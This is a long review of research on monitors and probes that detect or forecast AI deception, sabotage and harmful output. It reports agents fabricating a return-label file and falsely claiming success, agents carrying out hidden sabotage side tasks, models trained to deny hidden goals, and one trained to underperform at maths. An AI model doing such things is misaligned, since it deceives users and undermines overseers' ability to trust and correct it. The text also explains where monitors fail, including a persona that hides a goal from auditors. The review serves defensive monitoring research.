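The detector had an AUROC of 89.4 when given every step before the decisive one. Li and colleagues then removed the most recent steps one at a time, training a new detector each time. The AUROC fell to 84.9 with four steps removed and was 90.4 with seven removed. Taken at face value, these results mean the cover-up was as predictable with seven steps removed as with none.

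The same detectors averaged 51.2, barely better than chance, when given only the first step of each run. The average rose to 80.0 with the first ten steps, but with the first eleven, most detectors fell back to about chance.

### Why the two results differ

Both series use the opening part of a run, but one sets the cutoff by counting back from the lie or admission, and the other by counting forward from the start. Suppose one agent admits failure at step 10 and another invents a file at step 18. Counting back seven steps leaves the detector with steps 1 and 2 of the honest run and steps 1 to 10 of the deceptive one. Counting forward gives it the same number of steps from both.

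If deceptive agents tend to run for longer or shorter than honest ones, counting back lets the detector do well by recognising how far into the task an agent is, rather than whether it is being deceptive. Counting forward prevents this. Li and colleagues don't report run lengths by outcome, so it's unclear how much this matters.

The detectors were not retrained for the forward series. A detector trained on averages over many steps may misclassify a single step, and one trained on first steps might score higher than 51.2.

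The flat curve has another possible explanation. A run can only lose seven steps and still leave something to score if it has at least eight steps before the decisive one, so the short runs drop out as the distance grows. The scores at different distances therefore come from different sets of runs. Li and colleagues tested every detector at every distance, which gives a way to check whether this matters:

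| Steps removed in training | Tested with none removed | Tested with three removed | Tested with seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
| Three | 78.2 | 85.2 | 89.3 |
| Seven | 84.0 | 84.4 | 90.4 |

The scores in the right-hand column are high for every detector. The average over all eight detectors rises from 82.6 with no steps removed to 90.0 with seven removed. Even the detector trained on complete histories does slightly better without the last seven steps. I think the more likely explanation is that longer runs are easier to classify, though late steps might instead be noisy enough to confuse the detectors. Li and colleagues note that long runs come mainly from two of their five task types, the multi-stage ones.

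If so, the flat curve could hide a real decline as the distance grows. Comparing scores across distances on the same runs, those with at least eight earlier steps, would test this. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison or how many runs remain at each distance.

The drop at step 11 is also a reason for caution about the 80.0 at step 10. A real signal is unlikely to vanish in one step, so there may be few runs that long. All eight detectors scored between 74.4 and 85.3 at step 10, but they were scoring the same runs, so their results are not independent.

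The forward series is the better guide for live use because, as with reasoning traces, a live monitor has no way to measure how much is still to come, so it can't use the detector and threshold that suit the distance. Detectors transfer between distances, which helps a little because one detector could serve for all of them. It would still have to run from the first step, where the scores are weakest.

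It is also unclear what the detector picks up. An agent that has tried a broken tool three times is in a different situation from one that has found a plausible decoy file, and the situation alone may predict the outcome. Li and colleagues discourage the detector from using differences between task types, but it could still use differences within them. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses a stricter design for a related problem, in which agents are under pressure to join in bad behaviour. It scores only model calls made after the same pressure has been applied, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the pressure.

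### Steering the flagged runs

Li and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to intervene. For each layer, they subtracted the average state of deceptive training runs from that of honest ones, and added the difference to the model's hidden states whenever the detector flagged a run (activation steering). The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Unusable output |
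|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering turned 56% of the flagged deceptive runs honest, but it also turned 13 honest runs deceptive. Over the whole test set, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%. The agents always chose the most probable token, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the change. A comparison with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the steering vector's direction.

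The detector caught 216 of the 250 deceptive runs (86%) and wrongly flagged 48 of the 250 honest ones (19%). If only 50 runs in 1,000 were deceptive, it would flag about 43 of them at the same rates, along with about 182 honest runs. Steering would then do more harm than good unless it rarely affected honest runs. If it turned 27% of the 182 flagged honest runs deceptive, that would be about 49 runs, compared with about 24 deceptive runs turned honest.

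### Detecting sabotage and unspoken lies

The strongest recent results are for detection. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts covering 28 kinds of source material, and used it to train probes that combine several layers and, in the larger versions, many tokens. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work.

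After each of the agent's tool calls, the monitor inserts a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". If the agent has just sabotaged something, "No" is a lie. The monitor scores the hidden states once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and uses the difference between the two scores as the alarm signal.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7 and 98.0 in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. The gap was wider when both flagged 1% of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, one probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a much more expensive monitor based on Kimi K3.

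None of these results demonstrates early warning. Hollinsworth and colleagues label every step before the sabotage starts as innocent, so a probe that fired in advance would have counted as a false alarm. The results also depend on which question the monitor uses. In BashArena's long runs, general questions caused too many false alarms, so the monitor used a specific question about a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what to look for might not choose that question.

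The same probes can detect some lies that can't be identified from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and removed its reasoning. The denials looked alike, but only those about the model's own goal were lies. On five of the eight models, the probes distinguished the lies from the true denials with AUROCs from 90.4 to 99.7. However, the model's own probabilities for answering yes or no to "Did you respond truthfully?" did about as well without a trained probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3 compared with 90.8 for the probes.

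*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or a notice from management. In one, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent said so, but another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed that, and reported success. Of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user most often, in 114 of the 459 runs with a clear verdict, and Claude Opus 5 never did in 472.

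Outsiders can't access the hidden states of most of these models, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its hidden states. These probes reflect how GLM-4.7-Flash processes the transcript and can't show what the original agent represented. Each run's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, including those in the false report, so this too is detection rather than prediction.

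The probe's AUROC was 97.9 for outright false claims. But at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher.

### What counts as a lie?

All these scores depend on the researchers knowing which answers were lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often don't know this. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

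A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without any aim of misleading her. A probe that detects this reflex might miss a planned lie. The same doubt applies to probes tested on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a false statement is a lie. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction, so its false statement may not have been a lie.

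A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it kept giving that identity in its answers when questioned. This contradicts its answers in other conversations, but it may have been sincere in this one.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter what the agent believed. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues label what the agent did, and a user who receives a fabricated file is misled either way. Smith and colleagues accept that detecting such behaviour is useful, but they object to treating success at it as evidence that a probe would catch a strategic liar.

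Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by targeting any statement the model believes to be false, which is simpler. In most of their training data, the transcript contains the evidence, such as a tool result that the model then misreports. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and think it helps, but role-play and changed beliefs can make these labels uncertain too.

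Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers, and tried to verify that the models hold these beliefs. One model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine forms, which is evidence that the belief affects more than the answers the model was trained on.

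The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52, about the same as guessing, on the verified models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure comes from the threshold. The probe did badly on the gender secret even when the model had no extra training and was only prompted to keep it. This suggests that the kind of lie is the cause, consistent with Natarajan and colleagues' results.

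Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes the best-hidden lies, because researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they first detect its belief by some other means. A monitor that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to check the beliefs.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' high scores on hidden goals come largely from the same models, so better probes and more varied training data may overcome much of this failure. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

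Their lowest score, 63, was for a model trained to underperform at maths. They suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it out of context, in which case its denials weren't lies. The score rose to 93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, which supports their reading but also shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe has failed or the denials were wrongly labelled as lies.

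One of their models promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers but behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies with 2% false alarms. When it gave the same denial to a free user, the probe flagged only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would probably miss the goal.

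## How do monitors forecast harm while an answer is being written?

Monitors learn to forecast harm by training on labels that describe what comes later in an answer. Some learn to predict whether harm will begin within the next few tokens, and others learn to predict how often a prefix leads to a harmful answer. In published tests, both kinds mostly score higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a strong monitor trained to judge only the text so far. But there is little evidence that they warn earlier, because the tests rarely measure the distance between an alarm and the start of the harm.

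### Two kinds of label

Horizon labels are 1 only at the onset and in the H tokens before it, so they require a known onset. Suppose a ten-token answer turns harmful at token 7 and H is 3. The labels are then

0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0

Sampled-continuation labels don't require an onset, because they estimate the continuation risk from the share of sampled completions that turn out harmful. Suppose that, out of 16 continuations of the same ten-token answer, 2 are harmful after token 2, 9 after token 5 and all 16 after token 8:

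| Label | After token 2 | After token 5 | After token 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins within 3 tokens | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of harmful continuations | 0.13 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The text so far is harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If q is the sampled label and s is the monitor's output, the usual training loss is

loss = −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)]

This is lowest when s equals q, so the monitor learns to output 0.56 after token 5 rather than a yes or a no.

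A sampled label doesn't show when the harm would come. It can be 0.56 whether the harm would come at the next token or 300 tokens later. A horizon label includes timing but describes only one run. After token 5 it is 1, even though 7 of the 16 continuations were harmless.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Labelling every prefix of a 200-token answer takes 3,200 continuations at 16 per prefix. Kavumba and colleagues reduced this number by labelling every token near the start and fewer after that. A version that labelled only the first token and then every eighth one did about as well, and would need about 400 continuations for the same answer.

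*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how many continuations each label needs, using labels based on 128 continuations as the reference. With 8 continuations, 5.6% of prefixes were classified differently from the reference as safe or unsafe. This fell to 3.6% with 16 continuations and 2.8% with 32, so most of the benefit comes from the first 16.

### AERIC: a forecast from hidden states

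*AERIC*, released in May 2026, uses horizon labels with H set to 16. The monitor takes the hidden state that the model has already computed for each new token, at the eighth layer from the end, and compresses it to 128 numbers. Three linear classifiers then produce three scores:

- **Hazard (f)** estimates whether harm is about to begin. Its training labels come from FineHarm.
- **Support (c)** estimates whether the answer is safe, supportive or calming. It exists because a reply about suicide or illness can be emotionally intense and still be appropriate. The negative examples are unsafe answers, both just before the onset and after it.
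- **Prompt-relative drift (r)** uses the difference between the current hidden state and a summary of the prompt's hidden states. The training data pair a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, and the loss is zero only if the unsafe one scores at least 1 higher.

The monitor combines them into a raw score for each token, then smooths it over time:

g = f − αc + βr

m(now) = 0.3 × g(now) + 0.7 × m(previous token)

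The weights α and β are positive or zero, and the researchers chose them on development data. An alarm goes off when m reaches a threshold.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, and the three scores suddenly become f = 2.0, c = 0.5 and r = 1.0. Then g is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. If m was 0 before and g stays at 2.0, m rises to 0.60, 1.02, 1.31 and 1.52 over the next four tokens. The threshold in the main tests with Qwen3-8B was 1.39, so the alarm would go off at the fourth token. Smoothing keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer, but here it delays the alarm by three tokens of a 16-token horizon. If the support score c were 2.0 instead, g would be 0.5 and the alarm would never go off.

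The researchers tested the monitor on two kinds of data. DiaSafety and Harmful Advice contain finished replies, some of them harmful in ways that depend on context rather than on obviously toxic words. HarmBench DirectRequest and SocialHarmBench contain only harmful prompts, which the model answers while the monitor watches. These are the results with Qwen3-8B writing the answers, next to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream:

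| Measure | AERIC | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on DiaSafety | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| AUROC on Harmful Advice | 0.858 | 0.822 |
| HarmBench prompts with an alarm within 64 tokens | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| SocialHarmBench prompts with an alarm within 64 tokens | 68.5% | 7.2% |
| Added latency | 2.3% | 79.4% |

When Google's Gemma-4-E4B wrote the answers, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 46.6% of HarmBench prompts and 73.6% of SocialHarmBench prompts, compared with 32.8% and 29.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

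### What AERIC's tests measure

The AUROC figures come from the smoothed score at the last token of a finished reply. Each step keeps 70% of the previous value, so the last ten tokens account for about 97% of that score. The figures therefore measure how well the monitor classifies a reply from its ending, not when it would have raised an alarm.

They are also a poor test of the hazard score in particular. Its label goes back to 0 once harm has begun, so the correct hazard score is low at the end of a reply that turned harmful early. The ablation fits this explanation. On Harmful Advice, the hazard score alone had an AUROC of 0.687. Adding the support score, which was trained on unsafe text after the onset as well as before it, raised this to 0.843, and adding the prompt-relative score raised it to 0.858. On DiaSafety, the same additions raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.699 and then to 0.714.

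The lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is also uncertain, because the two monitors' 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets (0.684 to 0.743 against 0.651 to 0.713 on DiaSafety). A paired comparison on the same replies would be a more sensitive test.

The trigger tests measure alarms during the answer, but every prompt in them is harmful, and the system prompt told the model to answer without refusing. A monitor that fired on every reply would therefore score 100%. The researchers also didn't mark where harm began in each answer, so the tests can't show whether an alarm came before that point.

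The timing of the alarms suggests that many are reactions to the request. An alarm went off within 64 tokens for 64.4% of HarmBench prompts, and within the first eight tokens for 57.5%. A monitor that detected harmful requests without using the answer would produce the same pattern. It might still be useful, but it would be classifying prompts after a short delay.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream on these prompts is also unfair. The AERIC researchers set their threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of safe answers in a held-out part of their source data. They left the other guards at their default settings, which may produce far fewer false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream is also meant to flag an answer only once the text itself is harmful, so it may have been correct not to flag some answers in the first 64 tokens.

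The latency result is more solid, though it depends on the hardware. The researchers generated 64 tokens for each of 63 prompts on a single graphics card, where a second 4-billion-parameter model has to share computing capacity with the first. Kavumba and colleagues measured text guards that took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than Llama-3-8B needed to write a token. An operator who runs such a guard in parallel on separate hardware may see little added delay, but still has to pay for the extra computation.

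### StreamGuard: a forecast from text

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard, a guard that reads only the text and so works with models whose hidden states are unavailable. StreamGuard is a language model with a small linear classifier on its own final hidden state, and it scores every prefix in one pass through the text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses the same design. StreamGuard learns to predict the average harm score of the sampled continuations, and it counts an answer as unsafe only after two alarms in a row.

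They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe answers for which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. Both guards had 8 billion parameters:

| First alarm | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| After that sentence | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never | 4.9% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard raised more alarms on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but only because it missed fewer harmful answers. Of the harmful answers each guard caught, StreamGuard caught 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 97.6%. By this measure, learning to forecast helped the guard catch more harmful answers, but not catch them earlier.

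However, the test gives a guard little chance to raise an alarm earlier. In 91% of the answers, the first sentence is already unsafe, so a guard can raise an alarm at most a few words before the harm. The scoring also doesn't distinguish an alarm at the first word from one at the last.

On a set of safe replies that share vocabulary with unsafe requests, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its extra sensitivity therefore doesn't seem to come from flagging replies indiscriminately.

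The way researchers turn 16 continuations into a label affects how cautious the guard becomes. Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions on the highest and the lowest of the 16 scores:

| Label | Unsafe answers caught on time | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% |

The choice of model used to write the continuations also affects how many unsafe answers the guard catches on time. It caught 93.8% with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone and 85.9% with those from Qwen2.5 7B alone. The same prefix gets a lower risk label if the model continuing it more often stops short of a dangerous answer. To estimate the risk for a particular model, an operator would do best to sample continuations from that model.

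### ProbGuard: a forecast from output probabilities

Ordinary text guards receive only the token that the model outputs at each step, not the probabilities of the alternatives. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) used the probabilities for the first few tokens to detect jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues later combined token probabilities with labels based on sampled continuations.

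At each step, ProbGuard takes the monitored model's 50 most probable tokens. It looks up each token's vector in its own vocabulary, then averages the vectors, weighted by probability. If the monitored model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, the input for that step is 0.6 times the vector for "Sure" plus 0.4 times the vector for "Sorry". A fine-tuned language model takes the prompt and these averages and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. Since ProbGuard needs no hidden states, the same guard can monitor models with different architectures.

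To get the labels, Huang and colleagues used the monitored model to generate 16 continuations of each prefix, each up to 512 tokens long. A judge model marked each completed answer as safe or unsafe.

Huang and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the label (lower is better). Ten tokens into Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.115. A monitor that always forecast 0.5 would score at most 0.25. A perfect forecaster would still score above 0, because labels based on 16 samples contain random error. Judging by the gap between the 16-sample and 128-sample labels, the best possible score is about 0.005, and ProbGuard is not far from it.

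Most of ProbGuard's lead probably comes from its labels. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to judge the text so far, while the test measured how well guards predicted harm in the continuation. When Huang and colleagues kept the continuation labels but replaced the probabilities with the tokens the model had picked, the score worsened only slightly, from 0.014 to 0.016. The probabilities helped somewhat more when the guard monitored Llama-3-8B, improving the score from 0.029 to 0.023.

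Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop jailbroken answers after ten tokens. They applied six attack methods to 100 harmful prompts each from AdvBench and HarmBench. Without a guard, the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 53.8% of the time on AdvBench and 37.8% on HarmBench. ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.8% and 0.7%, while Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%.

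Ten tokens are rarely enough to give usable instructions, so most of these stops probably came before serious harm. But like AERIC's test, this one used only harmful prompts, and ProbGuard's training prompts were also all harmful. Huang and colleagues don't report how often ProbGuard would stop the answer to an ordinary request, so the low attack rate doesn't show that the guard is usable.

### Using a forecast to cancel an alarm

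A guard that classifies a partial sentence can also flag harm too soon. The words "how to overdose" look dangerous until the rest of the sentence shows that it is about preventing an overdose. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast for such cases.

One system checks the answer's tokens with a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When it flags a token, a second version of the same model writes a short summary of how the answer is likely to continue, reasons about whether the full answer would be harmful, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

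On four sets of sensitive but harmless prompts, with GPT-4o writing the answers, the system blocked an average of 7.2% with the forecasting step and 28.7% without it. The step hardly affected protection against jailbreaks, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with it and 12.0% without it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of forecasting from the effect of reasoning in general, since a second verdict without a forecast might have cancelled many of the same false alarms.

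The forecast makes the alarm more reliable but delays it. The main model keeps writing while the forecaster produces up to 1,024 tokens, so a harmful answer can continue until the block takes effect.

### Monitors that judge the text so far

The streaming content monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* learns from FineHarm's token labels. To make these labels, the researchers had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or benign. In the harmful sentences, they labelled the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and the rest as benign. If "Take the whole packet" were marked harmful, "take", "whole" and "packet" would be labelled harmful and "the" would be labelled benign. They had first asked a language model to pick out the harmful words directly, but found the results worse.

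The monitor raises an alarm once it has flagged k tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. As k goes from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. If the monitor flags tokens exactly as labeled, the user has already seen k harmful tokens by the time it raises the alarm.

Part of the training does look ahead. A second classifier judges the complete response, and the loss penalises the monitor when the response counts as harmful but none of its tokens do. If the response's probability of being harmful is 0.9 and the highest token probability is 0.2, the consistency score is

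1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Raising the token probability to 0.9 brings it to 0.91. This rewards a high score on any token of a harmful response, including tokens before the onset. In one of the researchers' examples, an answer explains that poaching is illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and a guide for people who want to do it anyway. The monitor reacted to the "However", though one example can't show how often this happens.

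The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 97.5 over harmful and benign responses. The researchers report that the monitor needed only 18% of a response on average and caught more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is also trained on labels that mark where harmful text begins, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. It too needs two flagged tokens in a row, so even a perfect detector would raise its alarm one token after the boundary. On the same 813 answers that Kavumba and colleagues later used, its first alarm fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. On 569 answers that included a reasoning trace, it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The Qwen team attributes the lower figure to the informal, loosely structured writing in reasoning traces.

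### What counts as a timely alarm?

These monitors all have results that sound like evidence of early detection, but the results use different definitions:

| Monitor | What it learns to predict | When an alarm counts as timely |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC | Harm begins within 16 tokens | Within the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens of the answer |
| StreamGuard | Average harm over sampled continuations | By the end of the first unsafe sentence |
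| ProbGuard | Share of harmful continuations | Within the first 10 tokens of the answer |
| Streaming content monitor | Harmful words | After a small share of the response |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | The text so far is harmful | Inside the first unsafe sentence |

A correct warning one sentence before the harm starts would count as an error under Qwen3Guard-Stream's definition but not under StreamGuard's. The other three don't use the point where harm starts.

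An alarm's timing is especially hard to interpret when it is given as a share of the response, because the share doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harm. In a 200-token answer, an alarm at 18% comes at token 36. That is 84 tokens early if the harm starts at token 120, as in the headache example, but 31 tokens late if it starts at token 5.

FineHarm probably contains many answers of the second kind. Its harmful responses to harmful prompts average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would typically appear around the second sentence, while an alarm after 18% of the response would come around the fourth.

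Reported figures for newer guards are similar. When *PGuard* (2026) detected an unsafe response, it did so within the first 10% of the tokens 86.3% of the time. *SentGuard* (2026) detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The evaluation in *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a streaming guard as correct if it flags an unsafe response at any point, so it doesn't measure how early the guard detects harm.

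In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) argues that the usual test sets can't show whether a guard avoids flagging an answer before it turns harmful. Most unsafe answers in these sets turn harmful near the start, so a guard can do well by reacting to the request. The team also checked FineHarm's token labels by hand and found a lot of noise.

SingStreamBench is designed to separate the two abilities. Some of its answers have a long safe opening before the harmful part, some have a safe opening and a safe ending, and others are refusals of harmful requests. People verified the 210 examples in the core set.

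On this set, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, in its stricter mode, separated unsafe answers from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.962. Its AUROC fell to 0.868 when the Sing Team scored it token by token, counting every token before the harmful content began as safe. On FineHarm the drop was smaller, from 0.993 to 0.955. SingProbe, the team's own hidden-state monitor, had an AUROC of 0.992 for whole answers and 0.960 for tokens on SingStreamBench.

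Token-by-token scoring exposes guards that react only to the request, but it also penalises real forecasts. If harm starts at token 120 and a monitor's score rises at token 110, the ten tokens in between count as errors, just as they would if no harm had followed.

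## Do alarms come before the failure or after it?

Alarms can come before the failure, but this depends on the model and on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The best evidence concerns repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. With false alarms allowed on 5% of healthy responses, probes on two of three models usually fired before the loop began, but the median alarm on the third came about 100 tokens after it began. With only 1% allowed, the median alarm came after the loop began on all three models. Researchers have not yet run the same test on harmful answers or lies.

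### A near-perfect score without a warning

De Negri and colleagues studied loops in three open models: Apertus-8B (from a Swiss project), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They let each model write up to 4,096 tokens. Looping responses always reach that limit, while most others end sooner. A trivial rule could therefore flag loops by giving a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the limit and 0 to every other token.

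On Apertus, this rule had an AUROC of 0.9990, but it can never warn of a loop before it starts. Its alarm comes at token 4,096, a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began.

The AUROC is so high because each response is scored by its highest-scoring token. Even random alarms reached 0.89 on Apertus, because looping responses are long and give a random alarm more chances to fire.

De Negri and colleagues also took a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998 and altered its output in two ways that don't affect AUROC. One version shuffled the token scores within each response, and the other kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. With false alarms limited to 1% of healthy responses, the original probe's first alarm came before the onset in 24% of the loops it flagged, compared with 96% for the shuffled version and 1% for the highest-score version. The shuffled version could not run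 live, since it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response, but the comparison shows that AUROC gives almost no information about when alarms come.

### Scoring alarms against the onset

The protocol that De Negri and colleagues propose, PREWARN, works as follows:

1. Decide which responses fail, and mark the first token of each failure.
2. On validation data, find the lowest threshold that keeps the monitor within its false-alarm budget.
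3. Run the monitor on the test responses with that threshold and flag every token that reaches it. The first flagged token is the alarm.
4. Score the flags before the onset separately from those after it.

For the loops, they sampled 10 responses to each of 3,630 prompts on maths, code, medicine and following instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that reached the limit and separated real loops from legitimate repetition, such as long enumerations. It also quoted the place where the repeating pattern first appeared, so the onset is the start of the first cycle, before anything has repeated.

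Human reviewers then checked all 1,024 of these responses in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops for each model but moved the onset in 26% of the loops for Apertus, 8% for Llama and 13% for Mistral. In ten Apertus responses, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so an alarm raised after the loop began could look like an advance warning.

With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, the probes wrongly flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy test responses from the same sources, so the thresholds carried over well. Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at that rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of cases when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

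PREWARN has three main measures of early warning:

- The early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures whose first alarm comes before the onset.
- The lead is the median distance from the first alarm to the onset, again over flagged failures. It includes late alarms, so the median itself can be late.
- Warning coverage is the share of tokens flagged in the 256 tokens before the onset.

Suppose four loops all start at token 1,000. A monitor first flags three of them at tokens 700, 900 and 1,200, and misses the fourth. The early-warning rate is two out of three, and the median alarm is 100 tokens early. Both figures leave out the missed loop, so they need to be read alongside the share of failures flagged at all, which here is three out of four. Warning coverage also needs a comparison, because a monitor that flagged every token would score 100%. De Negri and colleagues compare it with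 the share of tokens flagged earlier in the same responses.

### Which loops get a warning?

They trained a linear probe to output 0 until 256 tokens before the onset and 1 from then on, which rewarded it for firing early. On Apertus, the early-warning rate was 66% with these labels and 54% with labels that switched to 1 at the onset itself.

These are the results at a 5% budget for "frozen" probes, which use the model's hidden states as they are:

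| Model and monitor | AUROC | Loops flagged | Flagged loops with an alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length-limit rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens late |
| Apertus, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens early |
| Llama, length-limit rule | 0.9988 | 100% | 0% | 2,958 tokens late |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.9986 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens early |
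| Mistral, length-limit rule | 0.9995 | 100% | 0% | 3,688 tokens late |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.9916 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens late |

Anyone choosing by AUROC would pick the length-limit rule over the probe on both Llama and Mistral. AUROC is also a poor way to choose between probes. De Negri and colleagues compared 27 ways of training one on Apertus. Ranking them by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with their ranking by warning coverage on test data (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 means the same order). Ranking them by warning coverage on validation data agreed closely with that test ranking (0.94). Choosing a probe that warns early therefore requires validation data with marked onsets.

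To test whether the probes beat chance, De Negri and colleagues compared them with a monitor that flags tokens at random, at a rate that fits the same budget. When this random monitor flagged a loop, its alarm came before the onset 25% of the time on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. They also tested rules that need no training, some based on how much of the recent text repeats earlier text and others on how confident the model is in its next token. They conclude that none of these rules warns much more often than random alarms.

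That conclusion depends on leaving out the loops a monitor misses. Random alarms flag only about a third of loops, while the best repetition rules flag nearly all of them. Multiplying each early-warning rate by the share of loops flagged gives the share of all loops that get a warning:

| Model | Random alarms | Best repetition rule | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama | 10% | 36% | 59% |
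| Mistral | 6% | 20% | 26% |

By this count, the repetition rules warn three to four times as often as random alarms. They measure repetition over windows of 1,024 tokens or more, so they may be flagging responses that were repetitive from the start. The probes still do much better on Apertus and Llama, but only slightly better on Mistral.

Mistral's loops may be harder to predict because they start sooner. Judging by the length-limit rule's delays, the median onset is around token 410 on Mistral, compared with 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama, which leaves less text in which warning signs could build up. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signal on Mistral may be weak or absent until the loop begins. The Mistral probe flagged about 3% of tokens in the last 256 before onset and 5% of earlier tokens, so it gave no warning of an approaching loop.

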